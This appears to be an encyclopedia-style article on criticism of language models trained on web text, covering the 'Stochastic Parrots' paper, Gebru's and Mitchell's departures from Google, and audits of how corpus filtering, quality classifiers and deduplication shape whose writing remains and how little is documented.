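# Criticism of language models trained on internet text: data quality, faults and reliability

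## What the critics claim, and how these models are made

A language model is a computer program that estimates which piece of text is likely to follow a given stretch of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT are built around such a model. Companies build these models from enormous quantities of writing, much of it copied from the public web, and a number of researchers have criticised the practice since about 2020. The best known are the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender. They argue that web text is lopsided and full of prejudice and error, that nobody has a proper inventory of it, that its faults reappear in the models, and that people should not trust the results. Defenders of the models mainly reply that they have quickly become far more capable, and point out that in 2026 they proved famous mathematical conjectures that people had failed to settle for decades. In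 the defenders' view, the critics described an early stage of the technology and misjudged where it would lead.

### Predicting the next token

The software first cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words; a token averages about three quarters of an English word. Given a run of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Take the unfinished sentence "The nurse picked up the phone because". With made-up but plausible figures, the result might look like this:

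| Next token | Probability |
|---|---|
| she | 0.55 |
| the | 0.20 |
| he | 0.10 |
| it | 0.05 |
| all others together | 0.10 |

To write, the software draws one token from this distribution, as if rolling a weighted die, adds it to the sentence, and repeats the calculation on the longer sentence. Because the draw is random, the same prompt can produce different replies. This is one reason for the word "stochastic", which mathematicians use for any process that involves chance.

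The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, adjustable numbers that start out random. Developers set them in pretraining, the first and very large stage of training. The software works through the corpus, the text that the developers have collected, which nobody has to label or mark as true. At each position it compares the model's prediction with the token that follows. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token. If the sentence in the corpus goes on with "she", the penalty is −ln 0.55, or about 0.60. If it goes on with "he", the penalty is −ln 0.10, or about 2.30. An algorithm then shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have made the penalty smaller, and moves on to the next position.

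The average penalty over a whole corpus is smallest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. Suppose sentences like the one about the nurse continue with "she" five and a half times as often as with "he". A model that gave the two words equal probability would score worse than one that reproduced the imbalance. The formula doesn't measure whether the imbalance is fair or whether a sentence is accurate, and much of the criticism starts from that fact.

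A language model can't rely on a table of how often each sentence occurs, because most long sentences occur only once or not at all, and the model must assign reasonable probabilities to those too. Older n-gram models avoided this problem by looking only at the last few words, usually five or fewer. The Transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, uses far longer passages, and it kept improving as developers added parameters and text. Google's BERT had 340 million parameters and 16 gigabytes of training text. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and 570 gigabytes of text. Google's Switch-C, released in early 2021, had 1.57 trillion parameters and 745 gigabytes of text.

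After pretraining, a model can continue text, but it is not yet a useful assistant. Given a question, it may produce more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web. Developers therefore train it further, in stages known together as post-training. They adjust the same parameters using examples of good answers. They also collect ratings of the model's replies, from people or from other models, and use reinforcement learning to make highly rated replies more probable. When a computer can check a reply, for example by running tests on a program the model wrote, the result can serve as the reward.

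The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026) holds that "stochastic parrot" fitted the models that pretraining produced when tuning for specific tasks was in its infancy, but that today's models are nothing like them. This is right about how training has changed, but it is a weaker reply to complaints about the corpus, because post-training starts from parameters that the web text has already shaped.

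### The paper and the departures from Google

The phrase "stochastic parrots" comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, which Bender, Gebru and colleagues presented in March 2021 at a conference on fairness and accountability in computing. When they wrote it, Gebru led Google's Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell, and Bender was a professor at the University of Washington. According to CNN Business, the work began when Gebru messaged Bender in September 2020. Gebru told Fortune (2022) that they had seen a rush towards larger models with more data and computing power, and wanted to warn people against it.

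Google's managers ordered Gebru to withdraw the paper, and within two weeks she was out of the company. Both sides argued their case in emails, which Platformer published in full in *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research, wrote that the authors had shared the paper a day before its deadline, although Google required two weeks for review, and had submitted it without waiting for the reviewers. Reviewers later found that it "ignored too much relevant research". Dean gave as examples newer work on making large models more efficient and on reducing their biases.

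Gebru says she told Google's public relations and policy staff about the project before the writing began, and sent the draft to more than thirty researchers for comment. A week before Thanksgiving, a senior manager called a meeting at short notice and told her to retract the paper by November 27. Her own manager could read her the objections from a confidential document, but she could not find out who had written them. She told MIT Technology Review (2020) that she spent the holiday writing a six-page reply, and was then asked to confirm that she had either retracted the paper or removed the authors' names.

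The two accounts nearly agree on the timing. Vice reported that Gebru submitted the paper for internal review on October 7 and that it was approved a day later. They disagree about whether this was unusual. A letter from a Google staff group, quoted by Vice, cited internal data showing that most reviews took place just before the deadline and 41% after it, so the two-week rule seems to have gone mostly unenforced. As for the missing research, MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) found that the draft had 128 references and did mention several efforts to shrink models and measure their bias, but argued that these were not enough. Neither of Dean's examples concerns the argument about meaning, for which the paper later became famous.

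Gebru and Google also disagree about how she left. She had emailed her managers a list of conditions. By Dean's account, she demanded, among other things, the identity of everyone the managers had consulted, and said that she would otherwise leave and work on an end date. Google accepted this as a resignation. "I hadn't resigned", Gebru wrote on Twitter, in posts that Silicon UK's *Google Fires AI Researcher Timnit Gebru* reproduced. She said that she would take her name off the paper if Google met the conditions, and that otherwise she could "work on a last date" after her vacation. Google closed her account before she came back. Both sides describe much the same email, but they differ over whether an offer to arrange a departure is a resignation. Gebru had also emailed an internal list for women and their allies, telling colleagues to stop writing diversity documents because nobody was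 accountable for the results. Platformer reported that Google had found this second email inconsistent with what it expects of a manager, which suggests that the company was concerned about more than a resignation.

Google fired Mitchell soon after. Business Insider's *Google fires top AI ethicist 2 months after co-leader's ousting* reported that Google locked her account in January 2021 because she had downloaded and shared emails about Gebru's departure. On February 19 she announced "I'm fired." Google told Axios that she had broken its code of conduct and security policies by taking confidential documents and other employees' private data (*Google fires another AI ethics leader*, 2021). By then Mitchell had publicly criticised the company's treatment of Gebru.

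These events affected how the published paper credits its contributors. It lists Mitchell as "Shmargaret Shmitchell", of "The Aether". The slides for a later talk, Bender's *On the dangers of stochastic parrots* (2022), credit three more collaborators, Vinodkumar Prabhakaran, Mark Díaz and Ben Hutchinson, who are not among the paper's four listed authors. Gebru thinks the paper would not have attracted much attention if Google had not fired her.

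### Five claims

The question in the paper's subtitle is whether language models can be too big. Bender and colleagues answer that researchers were treating size as the main route to better results without counting what it costs, and that they should plan, select and document their data before they build. The first cost they discuss is environmental: training ever larger models takes a great deal of energy, and the resulting climate damage falls first on communities that gain least from the technology. The rest of their argument, together with what others have since added to it, contains five claims that supporters and opponents often run together:

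1. The training text does not represent people in general.
2. Nobody has adequately documented what the text contains.
3. The faults of the text pass into the model.
4. A model built only from strings of words has no access to their meaning.
5. The finished product does not work reliably.

Bender and colleagues argue that even a very large sample of the web is skewed. Some people have no internet access, and others leave sites where they face harassment. Crawlers, the programs that collect pages, tend to miss communities that few sites link to, and filters then discard some of what was collected. The researchers argue that people with dominant views are the most likely to remain at each step, and they cite surveys of Reddit users and Wikipedia editors as part of their evidence. Movements such as Black Lives Matter also change the words people use to discuss a subject, while a model keeps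 the usage of the years when its text was collected, a risk they call "value-lock".

Poor documentation is a separate complaint from skewed data, because a corpus can have either fault without the other. Bender and colleagues use the term "documentation debt" for the situation in which a corpus is undocumented and has become too large to document afterwards. They propose that developers budget for documentation at the start and collect only as much text as that budget can cover. Developers who followed this rule could hardly have built models on the scale of GPT-3, and Bender and colleagues would have accepted that.

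Experiments can test whether faults in the training text cause faults in the model. The paper relies on earlier studies that found stereotypes and abusive language in the output of BERT, GPT-2 and GPT-3. It also predicts a loop in which people publish biased machine text, developers collect it for the next corpus, and the next model repeats it. An opponent can accept every criticism of the corpus and still deny that the finished model has the same faults, arguing that post-training corrects them.

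The argument about meaning does not depend on the quality of the corpus. It is chiefly Bender's and comes from her earlier work with the computational linguist Alexander Koller. Even a flawless corpus, on this argument, would give a model only the form of language, the words without the things they are about. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" therefore describes a language model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" with no reference to meaning, and calls it "a stochastic parrot". People find this hard to believe, the paper argues, because they are so used to looking for an intention behind words that they supply one where none exists. The harm, on this view, comes when fluent text enters a conversation and no person or organisation answers for its truth.

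"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021) gives reliability the least attention of the five criticisms. It acknowledges that larger models had improved on many tasks, and its examples of harm mostly concern people misled by fluent output. In one case, Facebook's translation software turned a Palestinian man's "good morning" into "attack them" in Hebrew, and Israeli police arrested him. Gebru has since made a stronger claim. In early 2026 she told the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, that general-purpose models are "never going to be safe because you don't have a well-defined task", and that engineers should build specific tools for specific purposes. Her argument doesn't depend on claims about web text or meaning, and would apply to any machine that accepts every kind of input and can return every kind of output.

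Unreliability does not follow from the critics' other claims, though people commonly treat it as a consequence of them. A pocket calculator is very reliable without any access to meaning, and plenty of people who understand a subject well still make mistakes about it. A skewed corpus may do serious damage when a model describes people with disabilities, but no detectable damage when it checks a proof. Someone has to measure a product's results to find out whether it works. The same caution applies to the critics' opponents, since a model that performs brilliantly may still have been trained on text that nobody has documented.

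### The authors' position in 2026

Five years on, three of the paper's four authors have restated their views, partly because people had come to use the phrase differently from the paper. In March 2026 Mitchell published an essay, *No, "AI" is not a Stochastic Parrot*, in which she limits the term to language models and excludes the larger systems that companies assemble around them. She uses "parroting" to mean producing short spans that are probable continuations of the preceding text, not playing back whole documents. She sees the phrase as a guard against wrongly assuming that text that sounds human comes from a process that works as human thought does.

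Bender's *Stochastic Parrots: Frequently Unasked Questions* followed in May. She calls the phrase a description and aims her criticism at people's actions. The 2021 paper's recommendations are likewise about what researchers should do. In June Bender discussed the phrase again in an interview with *IEEE Spectrum*, an engineering magazine. According to AInauten's summary of *Emily Bender Sets the Record Straight on "Stochastic Parrots"*, she said there that the metaphor was never a label for all AI and was not an insult. She also told WHYY's *Artificial voices sound like us* that it was a way to "make vivid" the idea that these systems do not understand.

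Some readers think this description is false. Gyges, in *Polly Wants a Better Argument*, suggests that the 2021 paper should have been at least two papers, one raising valid concerns about the ethics of training and using such models, and another making a claim about meaning that is either irrelevant or wrong. Eryk Salvaggio (2026), a friendlier reader, goes through the parrot passage line by line in *🎯🦜* and takes its core to be that the systems produce fluent text without informed intention or accountability. Salvaggio hesitates most over the statement that the text is not grounded in any model of the reader's state of mind, because an industry now tunes models to please an imagined reader. This objection is fair, and it is based on post-training, which the 2021 paper hardly discusses.

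Gebru's 2026 interviews focus more on the industry's conduct than on the metaphor. In Scientific American's *Timnit Gebru*, in the summer, she called her field "corporate-driven and sloppy" and said that it neglects basic practices such as documenting data and not testing a model on its training text. In November, in Duran's podcast episode *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)* (2026), she described perhaps the craziest "AI summer" in the field's history, attributed the boom to money, and dismissed talk of a coming "machine god" as a story that helps a few companies gain control. When reporters ask how she knows that machine gods do not exist, she replies that she is not the person they should be asking. Her complaint about testing matters for the evidence of capability, because a model trained on the test questions may score well without being able to answer new ones. Money explains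 why companies might exaggerate, but finding out whether they have would still require examining the models.

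## How web pages become training text, and whose writing is removed

The critics' first claim is that the training text does not represent people in general. This text is selected in several stages. People publish only some kinds of writing on the web, crawlers copy part of it, and developers' programs then discard most of the copies. Many companies keep the details of this filtering to themselves, but the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, publishes its data and code. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports how many pages remained after nearly every stage of building the corpus for the institute's Olmo 3 models. The institute started with 252.6 billion web documents, and about 3.15 billion of these, or one in eighty, contributed text to the pretraining mix.

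### Who writes on the web

Bender and colleagues argue that younger people and people in developed countries write more than their share of web text. OpenAI built GPT-2's corpus from pages that Reddit users had linked to, and a 2016 Pew survey found that 67% of Reddit's users in the United States were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. In surveys of Wikipedia's editors, 8.8 to 15% were women or girls. The paper also cites a study of cases in which Twitter suspended the accounts of people who had received death threats and left the senders' accounts open. It adds that crawlers tend to miss some communities, such as older adults in the United States and Britain who write about age discrimination on their own blogs.

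The Reddit figures are ten years old, and they describe the people who selected GPT-2's text by posting links. They are only indirect evidence of who wrote the linked pages, since a young man may link to an article by an older woman. The Wikipedia figure describes writers, but Wikipedia and its sister site Wikibooks make up only 0.04% of the tokens in Olmo 3's pretraining mix. Their influence is mostly indirect, because several developers have used Wikipedia as the standard of good writing when judging other pages.

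*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) later looked at website owners directly, using the "about" pages of 10.3 million English-language websites from Common Crawl, the public archive that supplies most open corpora. Three quarters of the sites belonged to organisations. Among the individuals, most had creative or media-related occupations, and the United States and Britain were the most common locations. This suggests that organisations make up more of the web, and young men in forums less of it, than the 2021 paper might lead one to expect.

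In September 2026, Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues, in *FineWeb-CLaR*, tried to assign a country or territory to each of the 30.9 billion documents in FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two open corpora made from Common Crawl. They used only web addresses and could place just 25.6% of the documents, since an address ending in ".com" reveals little about location. Among those, the amount of text per region varied more than a hundredfold. British English was the largest group, with 1.33 billion documents, presumably because so many American sites use ".com" and could not be placed. Chichewa from Malawi, a language with millions of speakers, had 546 documents. Large totals can also mislead, because in a third of the language-and-region groups with enough text to analyse, more than half of the documents came from a single site. In 83 groups every document did, and the site was typically a multilingual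 portal or a content farm full of machine translation.

The same study partly answers the argument that size does not guarantee diversity. An earlier version of the study included only about one fiftieth of the English text, and the Caribbean seemed to be missing. With the full corpora, the researchers found at least fifty documents for each of 266 combinations of world region and cultural topic. Their topic labels are rough, and human annotators often disagreed about them, but the coverage result held when the researchers scrambled the labels to mimic the errors. Collecting more text did bring in more kinds of people, though nowhere near in proportion to their numbers.

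### From 252.6 billion documents to 5.9 trillion tokens

Olmo 3's developers started with 104 Common Crawl snapshots from mid-2013 to the end of 2024 and used a program to extract the readable text from each page's code. They then reduced the collection in stages.

| Stage | Web documents left |
|---|---|
| Text extraction | 252.6 billion |
| Simple rules and English filter | 38.7 billion |
| Removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion |
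| Removal of near-copies | 9.8 billion |
| Removal of repeated passages | 9.7 billion |
| Pages used in the training mix | 3.15 billion |

The first and largest cut comes from rules that don't depend on a page's subject. A list of banned words in web addresses removed 2.3 billion documents, mainly spam and pornography. Length limits removed the most, 103.4 billion, or about 40% of the pool. Another 56.5 billion had too many symbols or too few letters, and 32.1 billion had too much repeated text. The program then deleted boilerplate lines such as "items in cart", which left 7.1 billion documents with nothing worth keeping. A language classifier dropped 6.2 billion that it rated less than 65% likely to be English. Finally, the program discarded 9.3 billion that had fewer than five sentences or in which at least a fifth of the sentences looked suspicious, for instance because they contained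 many capitalised words. These published counts add up to slightly more than the total reduction. The whole operation cost about $11,300 in rented computing time.

Most of this material is no loss, but a rule against short pages also removes short posts, and a program that counts sentences can miscount when a writer leaves out full stops. The English filter excludes everyone who writes in another language, as its designers intended. The 6.2 billion pages it removed are an undercount of the non-English pages lost, because the earlier rules had already removed some. Lucy and colleagues found that language identification can also remove English pages from parts of the world where English is not the main language, because the method assumes that each page is in one language.

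Deduplication, the removal of copies, comes next. To remove exact copies, the software computes a short code from each document's text and keeps one document per code, which eliminated two thirds of what was left. To find near-copies, it breaks each document into overlapping runs of five tokens and measures the similarity *s* of two documents as the number of runs they share divided by the number of distinct runs in the two combined. There are too many documents, 12.8 billion, to compare every pair, so the software computes 286 random fingerprints for each, in 26 groups of 11. The probability that two documents match on any one fingerprint is *s*, so the probability that they agree on at least one whole group is 1 − (1 − *s*^11)^26. This is about 90% for documents that are 80% similar and about 1% for documents that are 50% similar. The developers checked the pairs that this method flagged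 and kept the most recent version. Finally, they cut out repeated passages of 500 bytes or more, which removed 14% of the text but few entire documents.

Deduplication probably does little harm to under-represented writers and may help them, because an article that a thousand sites have copied now counts once, the same as a post that nobody copied. Ettinger and colleagues mention earlier evidence that much-copied pages tend to be better. They deliberately discarded this signal so that they could later reintroduce repetition based on their own measure of quality.

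The developers used two classifiers for this. One sorted the remaining pages into 24 topics, such as politics or food. The other gave each page a quality score, which the developers used to divide each topic into twenty bands. They dropped the bottom 40% of every topic. The number of copies of each remaining page follows the curve *C*(*x* − 0.4)^*p* · e^(λ(*x* − 0.4)), where *x* is the page's position on a quality scale from 0 to 1. A program chooses *C*, *p* and λ for each topic so that the topic yields the planned number of tokens and the pages in each band appear at most seven times on average. If the best twentieth of a topic appears seven times and the topic's total size stays the same, that twentieth supplies 35% of the topic's text.

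The developers decided separately how much of each topic to include. They trained many small models on different mixtures, measured how well each model predicted the text of a set of test tasks, and calculated which mixture should give the best predictions. That mixture had a far larger share of science, mathematics, technology and software development than the web does. Web pages supplied 4.51 trillion of the 5.93 trillion tokens, or 76%, academic PDFs 13.6%, and program code 6.9%.

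### How a program learns what "quality" is

A quality classifier is trained on two sets of text, one that its developers regard as good and one of ordinary web pages. In the simplest kind, the software gives each word a weight, adds up the weights of the words on a page, and converts the total *t* into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−*t*)), that the page came from the good set. Training adjusts the weights until the probabilities fit the two sets. For example, if "hypothesis" had a weight of 1.2 and "gonna" a weight of −0.8, a page containing just those two words would have a total of 0.4 and a probability of about 60%. The score measures how closely a page resembles the good set, not whether it is true, useful or well argued, so the developers define "quality" when they choose that set.

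To filter web pages for GPT-3, OpenAI used Wikipedia, a collection of books and pages linked from Reddit as its examples of good text. The company reported that the filter removed unintelligible pages, but as Bender and colleagues observed, nobody had measured what else it removed. In 2022 Suchin Gururangan and several colleagues ran a reproduction of the filter on articles that students across the United States had written for high school newspapers. It was more likely to rate articles as high quality if they came from larger schools, in richer, better-educated and more urban postal districts. Because the students were of similar age and wrote the same kind of article, their social surroundings are a likely source of the difference. The filter's scores also did not align with other measures of quality, such as factual accuracy or literary acclaim.

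That result concerns a filter from 2020, and developers have since replaced the examples of good text. Olmo 3 uses three collections of dialogues and instructions, with answers largely from chatbots, along with ELI5, a set of questions and answers from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. Reddit also played a part in the earlier examples, but here it supplies the text itself. A high score now means roughly that a page reads like a helpful explanation.

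FineWeb-Edu, a popular subset of FineWeb, uses another definition of quality. Its makers had a language model rate pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, trained a smaller classifier to imitate the ratings, and kept pages that scored at least 3. Rules had already cleaned FineWeb, but *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) found that, on average, only 8.3% of its tokens in releases from before 2022 reached this threshold, and 9.7% in releases since then.

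Many later projects reused this classifier. *Apertus* (2025) describes training a Swiss open model on both FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Edu, a second corpus to which its makers applied the same classifier. *IMU-1* (2026) describes a small model whose developers raised the required score from 2.75 in the first stage of training to 3.2 in the second. Any systematic error in the classifier will therefore appear in several corpora that look independent.

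It makes errors. Its agreement with the ratings it learned from is 0.50, where 1 is perfect, although this measure counts mistaking a 2 for a 3 as a full error. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025) reports 0.48 for an Arabic counterpart. When its developers gave their model the rating instructions in both English and Arabic, the Arabic version tended to produce lower scores for the same pages. Whether a page passes can apparently depend on the language of the instructions.

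### Which topics and regions lose most

Lucy and colleagues ran ten common filters over their 10.3 million websites: five quality scores based on reference text, one set of rules, and four programs that identify English. The rules, which Google's DeepMind had written for its Gopher model, removed 19% of pages from sites about law and 47% from sites about women's fashion. They removed 16% of counsellors' pages and 42% of jewellery designers' pages. Removal rates varied much less by region, from 26% for Northern Europe and North America to 31% for Eastern Asia. This suggests that the rules mostly act on the format of pages, since online shops' catalogues have little continuous prose in any region.

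The reference-based scores acted more like filters for subject matter. When the researchers kept only the highest-scoring pages, a copy of GPT-3's classifier retained news and media sites most often. When they dropped only the lowest-scoring pages, it removed sites about homes and property most often, with cleaning services and personal blogs also in the top five. The Gopher rules had removed personal blogs less often than almost any other topic, so whose writing is removed depends heavily on the filter. Olmo 3 ranks pages within each topic, so a page about fashion competes only with other pages about fashion. This should soften the effect, but the developers' preference for science and software still changes the balance between topics.

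The results of filtering also depend on what text is on the web in each language. According to *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025), the Romanian part of FineWeb-2 has notably less text about science, mathematics and technology than its English counterpart, and more about finance and food. The same filter for educational text will therefore leave a Romanian developer with less to choose from.

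### African American Language

Critics objected early to block lists, which discard any page containing a forbidden word. Google's C4 corpus used one with about 400 entries, mostly sexual terms and a few racial slurs. Bender and colleagues argued that the list would also remove gay and transgender people's writing about their own lives, because of entries such as "twink", and writing in which minorities reclaim slurs. They had no figures for this, but *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) gives some for another group.

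The researchers studied African American Language, a variety of English with its own consistent grammar that many, but not all, African Americans speak. For example, "be" marks a habit in "He be driving", and "He at home" needs no verb. The researchers searched 12 open corpora, using samples of the largest ones, and counted the documents that a classifier labelled as this variety. Others had trained the classifier on Twitter posts.

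| Corpus | Documents labelled African American Language |
|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2 (sample) | 0.18% |
| Dolma | 0.12% |
| C4 without its block list | 0.11% |
| C4 | 0.07% |
| FineWeb (sample) | 0.03% |
| DCLM-Baseline (sample) | 0.01% |
| RedPajama | 0.007% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.0009% |

C4 exists with and without its block list, so the list's effect can be measured. The list reduced the labelled documents from 447,032 to 280,604, a loss of 37%, while the whole corpus shrank from 395 to 365 million documents, a loss of about 8%. A labelled document was therefore nearly five times as likely to be removed as the average document. A second program, which detects 17 grammatical constructions, found all of them less often after the filtering. The most common construction before filtering, the missing verb in "He at home", was much rarer afterwards.

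The reliability of these numbers depends on the classifier's labels, which Deas and colleagues checked. Three native speakers with training in linguistics read 1,054 of the texts from C4. They found recognisable features of African American Language in only 44.7% of the texts the classifier had given a probability between 0.5 and 0.6. The share fell as the classifier's confidence rose, to 23% for texts above 0.9. Many of the false matches were lists of search terms and rappers' names. The real share of African American Language may be even lower than the table suggests, unless the classifier also missed many genuine examples. The 37% is less certain too, because some of the text the block list removed must have been keyword spam.

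The texts in filtered C4 that did show the features were often poor examples. The annotators thought a native speaker was unlikely to have written 51% of them, and most of that 51% did not look like human writing. Others came from companies using slang in advertisements. About 12% of the labelled documents shared a run of eight tokens with hip hop lyrics, which are part of Black culture but do not show how people talk to a doctor or a chatbot. The annotators also rated 24.5% of the texts as reinforcing stereotypes and 28.9% as inappropriate for a model to produce. These two ratings are weak evidence because the three annotators agreed no more than chance on stereotypes and barely more than chance on appropriateness.

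Deas and colleagues then tested 16 automatic filters for language, toxicity and quality on pages from RedPajama-v2. Half the pages were ones the classifier had labelled as African American Language, and half were ones it had labelled as mainstream English. Thirteen of the filters gave lower scores to the pages labelled African American Language. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as reference text, which is surprising given the criticism of Wikipedia's editors. However, the researchers selected pages that the classifier had labelled with a probability of at least 0.8, and in C4 the annotators had confirmed fewer than a third of the labels in that range, so some of the filters may just have been removing junk. A second experiment avoided this problem by using interview transcripts, tweets and song lyrics of known origin. Eleven filters scored the transcripts above the tweets and lyrics,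 and twelve scored tweets above lyrics. This experiment included no mainstream English for comparison, so it can't show discrimination against African American Language as such.

The paper's best-supported finding is that African American Language is rare in training text. Its benchmark, African Americans' share of the US population, is too high, because many African Americans do not use the variety and those who do may avoid it on web pages. Even so, the variety makes up only 0.18% of RedPajama-v2, which was lightly filtered, so it was already rare before most filtering. Deas and colleagues suggest that the choice of sources may matter more than the filters. Natural conversation seldom appears on web pages, and strict filtering reduces the variety's share further. Its share in FineWeb-Edu is about a thirtieth of that in FineWeb.

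### What filtering gains, and what the scores leave out

Developers filter web text because the models trained on it then perform better, which is how people mostly judge a training corpus, according to *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025). The DCLM project trained comparable models on differently filtered versions of the same crawl and chose the filter whose models scored best. Olmo 3's classifier is derived from the one DCLM chose.

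Filtering improves models, though often modestly. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) reports models with 1.34 billion parameters that learned from different selections of DCLM text. A random selection gave an average benchmark score of 55.6, and a filter aimed at certain target tasks gave 58.1. The filter also raised the score on other tasks slightly, from 45.8 to 46.8. Another selection method, DSIR, raised the score on the target tasks by half a point but lowered it on the others by four. When the researchers applied the targeted filter to FineWeb-Edu, a stricter corpus than DCLM, the score was only 55.9. In Arabic, by contrast, stricter selection worked better. The educational classifier kept 136.9 billion words and a rival kept 170.6 billion, and the smaller selection produced the more accurate model. The Romanian team also found consistent improvements from filtered text.

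Olmo 3's developers measured progress in bits per byte, which is the prediction penalty of training in different units, so lower is better. Their preferred mixture of topics improved the average over 54 tasks by 0.056 but worsened results on 13 of them, by at most 0.035. They also compared ways of using the quality score, and the results show that a corpus can be too selective even by their own measure. Keeping only the top 5% of pages and repeating them eleven times gave 1.065 on question answering, worse than the 1.031 from keeping the top 30%. Their own curve for using the score gave 1.000.

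These experiments cannot settle whether a corpus is fair, because the tests contain little of the writing that filters remove. Deas and colleagues note that common benchmarks draw on academic exams and video captions, which are unlikely to include African American Language. A filter that removed all of it would probably not lower a model's scores. Benchmark scores and fair representation conflict here mainly because developers optimise what they measure, and nobody has measured representation. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point, citing quality filters as a place where developers' values enter a model without being stated.

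The two aims can also conflict directly, because a training run has a fixed number of tokens and a seventh copy of one page takes the place of another page. But the trade-off would probably be small. Raising African American Language from 0.1% to 1% of a corpus would displace less than 1% of the other text, and none of these studies shows that this would lower benchmark scores. Finding that much authentic text might be harder than making room for it.

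Some filters are gentler. For the Common Pile, a corpus of openly licensed text, a version of DCLM's classifier filtered the web pages at a very low threshold, so that it removed only noise. *FinerWeb-10BT* (Henriksson, Tarkka and Ginter, 2025) filtered lines instead of pages. A language model labeled 328,472 lines from FineWeb, 86% of them as clean, and a classifier was then trained to delete the rest, such as menus, copyright notices and spam. Small models trained on the cleaned text scored higher on a test of common sense, and reached their targets sooner even with up to 25% less data. The paper defines good text as continuous human writing from the main part of a page and expressly includes forum posts, blogs and recipes, so a page does not have to sound like a textbook to qualify. The researchers used a single benchmark and models the size of GPT-2, so it remains to be seen whether the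 advantage lasts in larger models.

Deas and colleagues acknowledge that adding more text would not be enough either. Collecting it without the speakers' consent may invade their privacy or add to the caricatures already in the corpora. The researchers also cite a study in which African American users preferred chatbots that reply in mainstream English. Those users want a system to understand how they speak without imitating it, but pretraining teaches a model to continue whatever kind of text it is given.

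## What the corpora contain, and why so little is documented

The published counts for Olmo 3 show how many pages each filter removed, but they do not describe the 3.15 billion pages that remained. The critics' second claim is that nobody has adequately described collections of this kind. In their 2021 paper, Bender and colleagues took the term "documentation debt" from software engineering, where it refers to code that programmers never explained. In a corpus, the debt consists of unrecorded facts, such as why developers chose a source, that would have been easy to write down during collection but are difficult or impossible to recover later. They argue that developers can't correct the faults of a corpus they don't understand, and that people harmed by the resulting model have no recourse. They recommend collecting only as much text as developers can document thoroughly.

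### Datasheets and data statements

Two of the paper's authors had already helped design forms for this purpose. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues proposed the datasheet in *Datasheets for Datasets*, first circulated in 2018. They borrowed the idea from the electronics industry, where components come with a sheet that lists their properties and limits. The makers of a dataset answer several dozen questions about why they created it, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, which uses it suits, how they distribute it and who maintains it.

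Bender and Batya Friedman's *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (2018) concentrates on the people behind the text. A data statement gives the reasons for choosing the texts, the variety of language, and the age, gender, ethnicity and native language of the speakers or writers. It gives similar details about anyone who labelled the text, and describes the situation in which people spoke or wrote. For Olmo 3's web pages, a data statement based on what the developers have published might look like this:

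| Entry | Possible answer |
|---|---|
| Reasons for selection | Pages from 104 Common Crawl snapshots that passed the filters and ranked in the top 60% of their topic for quality |
| Language variety | English, according to a classifier at least 65% sure; no breakdown by dialect |
| Writers | Unknown |
| Labellers | Programs, which learned "quality" mainly from chatbot answers and a Reddit forum |
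| Situation | Published on the web by the end of 2024; purpose and intended readers vary from page to page |

Developers can describe their own procedure precisely, but they know almost nothing about the people who wrote the text. More money would not help much, since most web pages don't give their author's age or native language. A data statement works well for a hundred recorded interviews, because the researcher can ask the speakers. To complete one properly for a general corpus, developers would have to collect text from people they can identify, which is a different way of building a corpus and raises its own privacy problems.

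### What the audits found

Other researchers have tried to supply some of the missing documentation by examining finished corpora. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, studied Google's C4 corpus and found that the website contributing the most tokens was Google's patent site, ahead of Wikipedia. Some of the patents were machine translations, and others were scans in which software had misread letters. In a sample of the corpus's pages, about 51% were hosted in the United States and 3.4% in India, which has one of the world's largest English-speaking populations. A server's location is only a rough guide to a writer's, because Indian sites can use American servers.

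The worst results came from small languages. For *Quality at a Glance* (2022), Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues asked volunteers to check samples of about 100 lines from each of 205 language-specific corpora in five public collections, three of which pair sentences with their translations. At least 15 of the corpora contained no usable text, and in many others less than half of the sentences were acceptable. Some had the wrong language label. Even people who did not speak a language could usually spot the problems, so it seems that nobody had checked these corpora before.

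Language classification errors affect rare languages most because those languages have so few real pages. Suppose that one web page in a million is in a certain language, and that a classifier labels 99.99% of English pages correctly but assigns the other 0.01% to that language. If most of the crawl is in English, the false pages will outnumber the real ones by nearly a hundred to one.

For *What's In My Big Data?* (2024), Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues built tools for counting and searching text and applied them to ten corpora totalling 35 terabytes. They found that about half of the documents in RedPajama were duplicates. To find personal data, they searched for patterns typical of email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses, then checked samples of the matches by hand. They estimated that the English part of mC4, a multilingual relative of C4, contained about 200 million email addresses.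 Many of these may be office addresses that their owners wanted people to find, which a pattern search can't distinguish from private ones.

Four years after Kreutzer and colleagues' audit, *SomaliWeb v1* (Dahir, 2026) examined the Somali part of HPLT v2, a multilingual corpus whose makers describe it as cleaned. Somali has about 25 million speakers. Of the 966,507 Somali documents, 17.3% were exact copies of others, apart from differences in capitalization and spacing. Of the rest, 10.7% were near-copies. A program that repairs garbled text changed at least one character in 56.1% of the documents long enough to keep. This figure may exaggerate the damage, because the program normally also straightens curly quotation marks and apostrophes, and written Somali uses the apostrophe as a letter.

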